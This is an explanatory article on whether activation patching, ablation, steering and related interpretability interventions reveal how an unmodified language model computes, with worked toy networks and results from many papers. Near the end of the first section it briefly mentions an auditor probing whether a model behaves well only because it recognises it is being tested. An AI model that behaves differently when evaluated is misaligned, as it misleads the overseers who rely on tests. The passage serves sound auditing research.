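# Do interventions on activations show how the unmodified model works?

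## What it means to intervene on a running model

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine learning in which researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In their standard experiment, called an intervention, they run the network on an input, change some of its activations partway through, and let the run continue. Activations are the values the network computes at each layer and token position while it processes an input. The intervention doesn't change the weights, which are set during training and are the same in every run. If the output changes, the altered activations affected it.

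Using an intervention's result to explain how the unmodified model works requires assuming that the internal state the intervention creates is realistic for the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, describe this assumption as fundamental and often untested. An intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. The resulting behaviour may then come from computations that ordinary inputs never trigger, and it may reveal little about the unmodified model.

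### From a prompt to a choice between two verbs

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one run of the model, called the forward pass, as a series of additions. Each token begins as a vector, which is a list of numbers looked up in a table. The vectors go through a stack of layers, and in each layer two kinds of component add to them. Attention heads bring in information from earlier token positions, while a feed-forward block (also called an MLP) works on each position separately. The running sum at a position is its residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called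 a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Another function turns the logits into probabilities.

This section illustrates the interventions with a short prompt from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of interpretability methods on grammatical tasks. The benchmark pairs "The author near the senators", which calls for *is*, with "The authors near the senators", which calls for *are*. Only the subject differs. The nearer noun is plural in both, so a model that matched the verb to that noun would wrongly predict *are* for the first.

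The usual measure of the choice is the logit difference, here the logit of *are* minus the logit of *is*. It should be negative for the singular sentence and positive for the plural one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust it more than other measures because anything that raises both verbs' logits equally leaves it unchanged, and because components add to it roughly linearly. But they warn that damaging the model makes its output more uniform across all tokens, which moves the logit difference towards zero. A partial shift from *is* towards *are* can therefore come from damage alone.

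### Five interventions on the same sentence

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on another input. A researcher runs the plural sentence and saves its activations, then runs the singular sentence and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. Whole-state patching copies the entire residual stream at a location. Repeating this across layers and positions maps where the subject's grammatical number matters. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) presents such a map for Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on similar sentences. In early layers, patching at the subject noun changed the verb. At layer 13, the information moved to the final position, and the attention head with the largest effect was in that layer.

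Ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with zero, an average, noise or a value from another input. Ablating the layer-13 head on the author sentence would test whether the preference for *is* depends on that head. This test is less specific than patching with the plural sentence, because ablation removes everything the head carried, including any information about topic or language. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and Ferrando and Sarti warn in their primer that zero and noise ablation can give the model activations unlike those it normally produces.

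Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation while the model runs: h′ = h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. Researchers can compute a direction for grammatical number by subtracting the average activation on singular sentences from the average on plural ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used a related direction, the main axis along which the head's outputs varied in English, and found that adding or subtracting it flipped the verb's number in Spanish. They chose α on a separate set of examples. The formula doesn't limit α, and a large enough value moves the activation further in the plural direction than any sentence would.

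Feature clamping uses a sparse autoencoder, a trained tool that approximates an activation as a sum of a few features. Each feature has a direction d and a value f, which is zero on most inputs. If one feature tracked plural subjects, clamping would hold its f at some value c throughout the author sentence, whatever the subject was. If the researcher then adds back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, clamping amounts to adding (c − f)d to the activation, which is steering with a strength that depends on the input. The choice of c matters as much as the choice of α. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires edits to a concept's value to stay within observed activation ranges or use sampled values of the concept. Grant and colleagues point to experiments that multiplied feature values by as much as fifteen.

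Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, patches only a part of the activation and learns which part. In its simplest form the part is one direction a, of length one. With the singular sentence as the base and the plural sentence as the source, the patched activation is

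h′ = h_base + [(h_source − h_base) · a] a

so that the activation takes its value along a from the plural sentence and keeps everything else from the singular one. The search starts from a random a and adjusts it, with the model's weights frozen, until the patched runs give the source's verb with as high a probability as possible. The larger versions learn a rotation of the whole activation and swap several of the rotated coordinates. The training target is thus the very output that the researcher hopes to see. This makes DAS good at finding directions that work, and it is also why a successful direction needs more scrutiny than one found without looking at the output.

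### A score for swaps, and a network small enough to check

Researchers grade such swaps by interchange intervention accuracy. They write down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, such as "store the subject's number, then choose the verb to match". For each pair of base and source, they work out what the algorithm would output if its stored value came from the source. The score is the share of pairs on which the patched network gives the same output. It is an average over the chosen inputs and interventions, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers report both choices with it.

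Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a network that one can calculate by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden values are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. It gets all four inputs right.

One hypothesis is that h₁ stores the first input. Copying h₁ from source to base gives the predicted answer for fifteen of the sixteen pairs of base and source, an accuracy of 94 per cent. The exception is the base (0, 1) with the source (1, 1), where the answer should change to "true" but stays "false" because 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26. The hypothesis is false despite its high accuracy, because h₁ mixes the two inputs. To separate them, DAS has to find the rotation that turns the hidden values back by 20 degrees. Swapping the first rotated coordinate then gives the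 right answer for all sixteen pairs.

### Natural and off-distribution states

The four inputs to the same small network produce the hidden states (0, 0), (0.94, 0.34), (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). These four states are its natural distribution. For a language model, the natural distribution is the range and combinations of activations that ordinary inputs produce in the unmodified model. Any internal state outside the natural distribution is unnatural, or off-distribution. For some purposes, Grant and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a state meant to stand for a plural subject has to lie among the states that plural subjects produce. Nobody can list all the natural states of a language model, so researchers estimate them from samples.

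A state can be off-distribution because a single value is too large. To illustrate what an intervention is, Geiger and colleagues set h₁ to 1.34 on the input (0, 1), which moves the output from −1.2 to 0.48 and the answer from "false" to "true". No input gives an h₁ above 0.94. A state can also be off-distribution when every value in it is ordinary. Copying h₁ from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (0.94, 0.94). Each value occurs naturally in its position, but the two never occur together. Swapping values in the rotated coordinates avoids both problems because it always produces one of the four natural states.

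Patching in a transformer mostly produces unusual combinations of activations. If a researcher copies the vector for *authors* into the singular sentence before the first layer, the result is the same as a run on the plural sentence. Copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer also gives the plural sentence's output. Between these extremes, the copied vector comes from a real run but does not match the activations around it. After ten layers, the positions of *near*, *the* and *senators* may already hold information from the singular *author*, so later layers receive both singular and plural information.

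*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related effect called context distortion, which arises in tests of circuits, the subsets of components that supposedly carry out a task. The usual test replaces the signals from everything outside the circuit and checks whether the circuit still reproduces the model's behaviour, so the circuit has to compute in an altered context. The paper compares pairs of candidate circuits on four tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits, a standard score rated the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well as the better one.

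Intervening on activations changes the model even when its weights stay the same, because the weights are only part of what determines the output. In the formal definition that Geiger and colleagues give, an intervention of this kind yields a new model, identical to the old one except in the mechanism that computes the altered values. The original network computes its state from the author sentence alone, while the patched one also draws on a second sentence that is not in the prompt. A result about the patched network carries over to the original only if the untouched parts work the same way in both. That needs separate evidence when the patched state is off distribution, but it is easy to accept when the state is natural, because some real input would have put the later layers through the same computation.

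### Three kinds of claim

How much separate evidence an intervention needs depends on what it is meant to establish. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from an unnatural state depends on the claim being made. We can distinguish three kinds of claim. A claim about mechanism concerns how the unmodified model computes something on ordinary inputs. A claim about control is only that intervening at a given place can change the behaviour. A forecast concerns what the unmodified model would do in use.

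The state (0.94, 0.94) in the small network shows how these claims differ. It makes the network answer "true" on the input (0, 1), so h₁ can control the answer, even though the state is unnatural. The swap also gave the answer that the hypothesis about h₁ predicted, yet the hypothesis is false. The result happens to match the unmodified network's answer on (1, 1), although the network reaches that answer from a different hidden state.

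In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) studied six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In each, Schiffman found a single axis in the later layers that governs subject–verb agreement, and flipped it by reflecting each activation through the average. For "The key next to the cabinets", the flip lowered the probability of *is* from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of *are* from 0.06 to 0.75. Schiffman also scored how often a model leans further towards a plural verb on a plural prompt than on a singular one, where 0.5 is chance. Flipping the axis lowered this score from between 0.81 and 0.93 to below 0.10 in every model. This is about as strong as evidence of control can be. It would be weaker if the flip were unreliable or damaged the rest of the text, and an unnatural state matters only if it leads to one of those problems.

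The flip is weaker evidence for a claim about mechanism. Schiffman notes that testing the axis by keeping only it or by removing it does not imply that the intervention stays in distribution, and the same caution applies to the flip. The flipped state might produce *are* through a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, count an intervention as misleading about the natural mechanism if its result depends on later computation that does not occur in natural runs with the same output.

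The removal test gives some reason for caution. If the axis carried all the information about number, removing it should leave the models at chance, but their scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.24, so they tended to prefer the wrong verb. The prompts contained a second noun of the opposite number, which may have determined this preference, or the removal may have disturbed the later layers. Either explanation is consistent with the scores. Schiffman also has evidence from ordinary runs, where an activation's position along the axis predicts the model's preference between the verbs. Because this evidence involves no intervention, it supports the mechanism in a way that a larger change in preference after an intervention could not.

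A method can give better control over a model without giving better evidence of how the model works. Arora and colleagues found that DAS is powerful enough to make a model produce arbitrary pairings of inputs and outputs, including ones it never learned. On Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, directions from DAS had an average effect of 9.95 on their scale, against 3.42 for those from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. After they corrected for how well each method could impose an arbitrary pairing, the probe scored higher, at 3.79 against 2.48 for DAS.

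An intervention can support a forecast about the unmodified model only if the altered state either occurs in real use or leads to the same behaviour as a state that does. Schiffman's flipped run does not predict what the unmodified model writes after "The key next to the cabinets", where *are* has a probability of 0.06. For grammar, anyone can check the behaviour directly by typing the plural sentence. The difficulty arises when nobody can write the input that would settle the matter. For example, an auditor may suspect that a model behaves well only because of evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested. The auditor can steer against the internal signs of that recognition and treat the resulting behaviour as a preview of ordinary use. But the steering may change the behaviour every time, and so pass any test of control, while creating a state that ordinary use never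 produces.

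## How far patching and ablation move internal states

Patching and ablation often move a network's activations outside their natural distribution. Many kinds of patching are bound to do this once a researcher tries enough pairs of inputs.

### Two natural points that combine into an unnatural one

Suppose that a layer has only two values, and that the states it produces for plural subjects fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. A researcher takes two of these states, c + u and c + v, and copies the first value of c + u into c + v. The patched state is c + (u₁, v₂), and its distance from the centre is √(u₁² + v₂²). Grant and colleagues choose u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), which give the rightmost and topmost points of the disc. The patched state is then r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent further than any state the layer produces for plural subjects, even though both inputs had plural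 subjects and each patched value occurs in one of the two original states.

This proves that such pairs exist, but not that they are typical. For two points drawn uniformly at random from the disc, about one patch in ten lands outside it.

Grant and colleagues also work out which sets of natural states avoid the problem. In such a set, swapping any coordinates between any two members must always give another member. They prove that this holds only if the set contains every combination of the coordinate values found in it. This is because patching can build any such combination one coordinate at a time, taking each value from a member that has it, and every step stays inside the set. Among convex sets, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, which rules out discs, ellipsoids and tilted boxes.

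This explains why rotating the axes helped in the small network from the previous section. Its four hidden states are the corners of a tilted square, and the rotation that DAS finds turns the square upright.

Patching a coordinate in a language model is guaranteed to produce a state the unmodified model can reach only if any value of that coordinate can occur alongside any values of the others. Correlations between activations make that unlikely. The same argument applies when each coordinate is a larger piece, such as the residual stream at one token position, so it also covers patching the whole state at a position.

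### Measured distances in language models

Grant and colleagues then measured three methods in models from Meta's Llama family:

- For mean-difference patching they repeated an experiment by Feng and Steinhardt on how models bind entities to their attributes. They added the difference between two average activations to individual activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions at every layer.
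- For sparse autoencoders they took 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model and replaced each with its reconstruction, without changing any feature.
- For DAS they took 1,000 patched vectors from a published experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters.

The researchers measured the straight-line (L2) distance between each altered vector and the natural vector it was supposed to reproduce. They also compared the whole set of altered vectors with the natural set using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least average distance that the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. Two samples of natural vectors also differ somewhat, so the baseline was the distance between the natural sample and the natural vectors that the altered ones were supposed to reproduce. The distances for all three methods exceeded this baseline, although interventions of these kinds often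 achieve high accuracy on behaviour. The plot for mean-difference patching shows a mild case, because the researchers chose layer 10, where the Earth Mover's Distance was smallest.

Grant and colleagues say that the measurements show only that divergence occurs, not that the methods are invalid or that claims based on them are wrong. The next section discusses whether divergence does harm. The measurements also cover only one setting per method, and a gap between two groups of vectors doesn't show whether some other prompt could have produced a particular altered vector. The autoencoder result still matters for feature clamping, because it means that the activation has already moved before anyone clamps a feature. Adding the reconstruction error back removes that part of the shift.

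### What each ablation value deletes

To remove a component, a researcher has to put something in its place. In the table, A(x) is the component's activation on the prompt x, and X′ is another prompt drawn at random from the same set.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including signals that are the same on every prompt | Nothing |
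| Gaussian noise | A(x) + random noise | An amount of detail that depends on the noise level | A degraded copy of the original |
| Mean | The average of A(X′) | Whatever varies between prompts | Whatever is constant across prompts |
| Resampled | A(X′) | What was specific to x | Whatever is constant, plus details specific to X′ |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a matched prompt with one fact changed | The changed fact | Most other information about x |
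| Optimal | The constant a* that best preserves the model's output | Whatever was specific to x | One constant, tuned to the task |

Although zero is an arbitrary value, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, then repeats them with mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can push later, relevant ones off distribution, because all components read from and write to the same residual stream. In its experiments, the researchers had to keep more components in the circuit to maintain performance when they used zero ablation.

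Adding noise has a different weakness, because the result depends on how much noise the researcher adds. In causal tracing, the best-known version, researchers add noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, then look for activations that restore the answer when copied from a run without noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly less noise than the original experiments used, the model can recover the correct answer without any copied activations.

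Averages keep what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. But the average of several natural states may not be natural itself. In the small network, the four hidden states average to (0.30, 0.64), which no input produces. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) cites two other objections from earlier work, that mean ablation can affect measured performance unpredictably and that it removes variation the model may depend on.

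In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later layers needed, and only this effect reflects how much the model needed the component. Spoofing inserts false information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or may conflict with the rest of the state and produce activations that did not arise in training.

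To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the activation with the constant

a* = argminₐ E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. The constant with the lowest expected loss is a*, which is found by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower expected loss. Even a random replacement can't, because its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, and that average can't be lower than the lowest of them.

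Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using a standard task called indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of the loss under resampling and 33.0 per cent of the loss under mean ablation. The optimal constant contains no more information about the prompt than the other three replacement values do, so Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under those methods to spoofing. On that reading, most of the loss under the usual ablations comes from the replacement value.

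The choice also changes where researchers locate a behaviour. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, once with noise and once with an optimal constant in place of the subject. At the last token, the best window of five attention layers restored 20.2 per cent of the lost probability with noise and 42.6 per cent with the constant. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average was higher with noise, at 7.0 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent for the constant. The effects were therefore concentrated in fewer layers with the constant than with noise.

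But a* is optimized only for its effect on the output, so it may be a value that no prompt produces, as long as the later layers respond to it much as they do to the original. Low loss shows that those layers can still produce a good output from a*, but it doesn't show that they process a* as they would an ordinary activation.

### Natural parts in an unnatural combination

In Li and Janson's comparison, resampling did more damage than substituting the mean, although it seems to avoid the problem because every value it inserts comes from a real run. Suppose that we replace one head's output on "The author near the senators" with its output on a random prompt about several dogs. The new output is natural for that head, but it gives the later layers a plural signal for the subject while other heads still give them a singular one. The average over many prompts would have been vaguer, so it would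 have conflicted less with the other heads' signals.

Counterfactual prompts reduce such conflicts by changing only one fact. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend them partly because they tend to keep the model closer to its normal distribution than zero or mean ablation does. They also came closest to optimal ablation among the usual methods on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 88.9 per cent of the loss under counterfactual ablation. However, broad behaviours may have no suitable matched prompt.

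Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much a component's effect depends on the unpatched remainder. Take an original prompt and an altered one. A researcher can copy a component's activation from the altered run into the original run, which is called noising, or from the original run into the altered run, which is called denoising. If the component's effect didn't depend on the remainder, both would give the same answer. The difference between them is the interaction:

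INT = Y(original) − Y(altered, component from original) − Y(original, component from altered) + Y(altered)

where Y is the model's output score. Two of these four runs are ordinary and two are mixtures. The paper proves that the interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves between the four states.

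Pairs of similar prompts should therefore cause little trouble, and the measurements support this. On subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On IOI in GPT-2 medium, with all the names changed, the correlation fell to 0.15. The example of the author and the senators is therefore unusually safe. Interaction shows how far a result depends on the mixture that the patch created, but it doesn't test naturalness, since two natural states can also interact.

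Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with their values from a prompt with other names, and the logit difference fell by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads of the known IOI circuit lowered it more, by about 4.7. The larger replacement may have done less damage because the 144 outputs were at least consistent with one another.

Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis being tested to try to control which activations are mixed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes the method as resampling activations from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is that a head carries only the subject's number, we may replace its output on the author sentence with its output on any other singular sentence, and the model should still prefer *is*. When the hypothesis is right, the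 mixed activations should conflict only over details that do not matter. The combined state may still be one that no prompt produces, and Grant and colleagues list causal scrubbing among the methods that introduce divergent states by design.

Few circuits pass this test. The work on weight-sparse transformers reports that its circuits fall short of full causal scrubbing. Even one of the method's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so the researchers used mean ablation instead. The full test also takes a lot of computation, because it treats every path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

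### Circuit scores that change with the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness score is the percentage of the full model's performance that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. They often measure performance by logit difference. Miller and colleagues compared seven influential papers and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They rescored the hand-built IOI circuit, which originally scored 87 per cent under mean ablation. Under other reasonable procedures, it scored above 100 per cent or below zero.

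The scores depended on several choices. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating individual connections between components gave higher scores than ablating whole components, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions that the circuit leaves out. Averaging the percentage over prompts gave much higher scores than taking the percentage of the averages. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit with a good average could still fail on some of them.

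Some of this variation has a principled cause, which Miller and colleagues demonstrate with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. For each position in a text, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every text. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it, so the connection becomes essential. Both results are correct, but for different questions, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to include the components that determine that the next word is a name, whereas mean ablation leaves that information in place.

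This can't account for all the disagreement, because spoofing also affects some of the scores. Li and Janson searched for circuits better than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29 per cent lower than the hand-built circuit's. Under mean, resampling and counterfactual ablation, circuits with fewer connections had losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. How close the hand-built circuit is to the best of its size therefore depends on the values that replace the rest of the model.

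Circuit scores in newer models also depend on the type of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for a task on Python documentation by replacing excluded connections with their values from a matched prompt. When the researchers switched to mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well after the switch generally kept most of the model's connections, which suggests that scores depend more on the type of ablation when more of the model is ablated.

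*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Removing the few attention heads responsible lowered its accuracy on the shifted answers to 0 per cent and raised its accuracy on the ordinary sums to 100 per cent. The result was the same whether the heads' outputs were replaced with zero, a mean or a value chosen for each prompt.

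The ablation value can also affect how individual components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others fail, and scored each method on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with noise and 0.753 with the mean. The paper's own ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four. Results can therefore agree across ablation values, and researchers can check whether they do. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) checks for agreement by testing a fixed set of heads with removal and with patching in both directions, without assuming that the three must agree.

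### When patching and ablation disagree about a component

Patching and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component even when nothing unusual happens in the later layers. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network whose components each add a number to the final score. Patching a component changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two inputs, while ablating it changes the score by the size of its contribution on the current input. Either change can therefore be large when the other is small.

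In Khemais's hypothetical example, two heads determine the logit of *are* minus the logit of *is*. Each contributes −0.5 on the singular sentence and +1 on the plural one, so the totals are −1 and +2 and the model chooses the correct verb both times. Patching either head from the plural sentence into the singular one gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the verb to *are*. Zero-ablating either head on the singular sentence gives −0.5, so the verb remains *is*. Mean ablation also leaves the verb unchanged, because replacing one head's contribution with the average of 0.25 gives a total of −0.25. Patching therefore suggests that each head controls the verb, while ablation suggests that the model can do without either of them.

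The two methods disagree in this example without any hidden pathway or self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated component. Such a disagreement may therefore mean only that several components contribute to the same result, and it doesn't by itself show that either intervention caused abnormal computation.

Khemais ablates by editing weights rather than activations, but proves that, for a single component, removing a direction from the output weights has exactly the same effect as removing it from the activation. In one small transformer trained to look up values by their keys, patching a single feed-forward block changed the answer in 85 per cent of cases, while ablating the same block left 57 per cent of answers correct. This result is milder than the theoretical example because the networks in the study had to reach at least 95 per cent accuracy before any ablation. The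 block mattered, but less than patching alone would suggest.

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) found that zeroing a component's output and swapping it can give different results in pretrained models. The study replaced each component's output at the last token either with zero or with its output on another prompt, and compared how much the model's score changed. On factual prompts in GPT-2 small, zero ablation ranked the first feed-forward block ninth of 24 components, while the paper's combined measure ranked it first. Swapping the block's output had 2.31 times the effect of zeroing it. On the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the output from a prompt about a carnival in Cologne moved the correct answer from first place to ninety-fifth.

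Guo and colleagues conclude that the block carries content, mainly about which relation the prompt asks for. The effect of the swap fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when both prompts asked for the same relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared just the subject. But a wrong relation would also make the swapped output clash with the rest of the state, so spoofing could contribute to the same pattern. To guard against this, they chose similar donor prompts and flagged effects too large for their statistical model. No factual swap triggered the flag. These checks compare output scores and broad measures of each layer's contribution, so they could miss a combined state that is unnatural in other ways.

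## When an off-distribution state misleads and when it does not

An off-distribution state can mislead only if something in the later computation responds to what is unnatural about it. Grant and colleagues build their theory on this point. They call a divergence harmless when it does not affect the computation that a claim is about, and pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in only some contexts. Their examples are small enough to recalculate by hand, and the results support the theory but weaken one of the paper's arguments.

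### Changes with no effect on later computation

The simplest case is a single weight matrix W, which turns an activation h into Wh. Its null space is the set of changes v for which Wv = 0. Adding such a change to h does not affect the result, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh. In a talk on the paper, Grant and colleagues gave the example of a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) and the change (1, 1). The first row gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gives 2 − 2 = 0.

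The totals are zero because the terms in them cancel. In the first row, the change adds 1 through one weight and subtracts 1 through the other. A claim about what the whole matrix computes is therefore safe, but a claim about what each weight contributes may be wrong.

Most claims concern more than one matrix, so Grant and colleagues extend the definition to any function ψ and any set X of activations:

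N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

The behavioural null space of a function ψ is the set of changes to its input activations that leave its output the same. Usually ψ is everything the network computes from the altered layer to the output. A change in this set can't affect a claim about how the output depends on that layer, but it can affect a claim about the steps in between, because one layer may respond to the change and a later layer may cancel the response.

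In a transformer, knowing that a change lies in the null space of one matrix does little to rule out an effect, because the change may affect another component that reads the same residual stream. The model also rescales the stream before each block according to its overall size, so a change in a matrix's null space can still alter the size of the other signals that matrix receives.

Some unnatural combinations of activation values are harmless. Grant and colleagues describe an idealised network in which two parts of an activation vary together on natural inputs, but the later layers use only the sign of one of them. Suppose that a coordinate is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, that its size varies with another coordinate, and that only its sign affects the verb. Copying it from one plural sentence into another may produce a pair of values that never occur together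 naturally, but the verb stays the same. The unnatural pair does not undermine the claim that the coordinate's sign controls the verb. A researcher may even want to make changes in the null space, where they should not affect the output, to check that they have no effect.

### One patch, two routes to the same answer

The main example of a pernicious divergence is a network with four input values, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units:

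u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, and a unit at zero is inactive. The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and zero means class B. Each class has two natural states.

To turn class B into class A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages. Class A averages (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and class B averages (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the difference is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

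| State | Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B₁ + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B₂ + δ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of class A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

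The patch works both times. The whole score for B₁ + δ comes from u₃, which is inactive in all four natural states. This unit is a hidden pathway, so the successful flip does not show how the network recognises class A on natural inputs.

This is not true of B₂ + δ, although Grant and colleagues write as if it were true of the patch in general. For B₂ + δ, u₃ stays at zero and the score comes from u₁, the same unit that identifies A₁. All three hidden units have exactly the same values as for A₁, so anything computed from them is also the same. The change from A₁ to B₂ + δ, (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5), alters the inputs to u₂ and u₃, so it isn't in the null space of the weight matrix. But both units stay inactive, so the change is in the behavioural null space at A₁.

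Neither a success rate nor a measure of distance would distinguish the two flips. Both patched states are 0.5 from the class-A average and 0.87 from each natural class-A state. They differ only in whether h₄ is above or below zero. Distance has a similar weakness in language models, where Liu and Chen found that it was poor at detecting flips that depend on hidden pathways.

Even B₂ + δ can mislead about the steps inside the network. In A₁, the input to u₁ includes 0.75 from h₁ and nothing from the other values. In B₂ + δ, the same 0.75 consists of 0.375 from h₁, 0.125 from h₂ and 0.25 from h₄. Someone studying the patched run might conclude that h₄ helps signal class A, although h₄ is zero in both natural class-A states.

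The network also shows how the two kinds of null space differ. The change (2, 0, 5, −3) is in the null space of the weight matrix, so adding any multiple of it has no effect. The change (0, 0, 0, −0.9) is in the behavioural null space for the two class-B states, since both still score zero. Doubling this change activates u₃, which raises B₁'s score to 0.8 and makes it class A. A change in the behavioural null space may therefore be harmless at one strength but harmful at a higher one.

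A hidden pathway does not have to be an inactive unit. Grant and colleagues give a second network whose decision depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

On natural inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect y. Take (1, 1, 1, 1) as the base, where y is 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) as the source, where y is −1. Copying h₂ from source to base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), where y is −1, as it is for the source. The patch changes y only by breaking the balance between h₁ and h₂, which were both already active, but a researcher who believed that h₂ stored the decision would take the result as confirmation. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. Researchers disagree about how often trained models contain the related dormant directions, along which natural activations don't vary.

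### Projecting the patched state back

To support their reading of the mean-difference example, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the convex hull of class A, which means moving it to the nearest point in the set of all weighted averages of natural class-A states. Afterwards, u₃ is inactive and the network no longer answers A. They take this to confirm that the flip came from the divergence and not from a mechanism that operates on natural states.

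In this network the convex hull is the line segment from A₁ to A₂, whose points have the form (1 − t, t, 1, 0) with t between 0 and 1. The nearest point to each patched state is at t = 0.5, the average of class A. The network gives this average a score of zero and assigns it to class B (last row of the table). It is the only point on the segment with that result, because u₁ is active when t is below 0.5 and u₂ is active when t is above 0.5.

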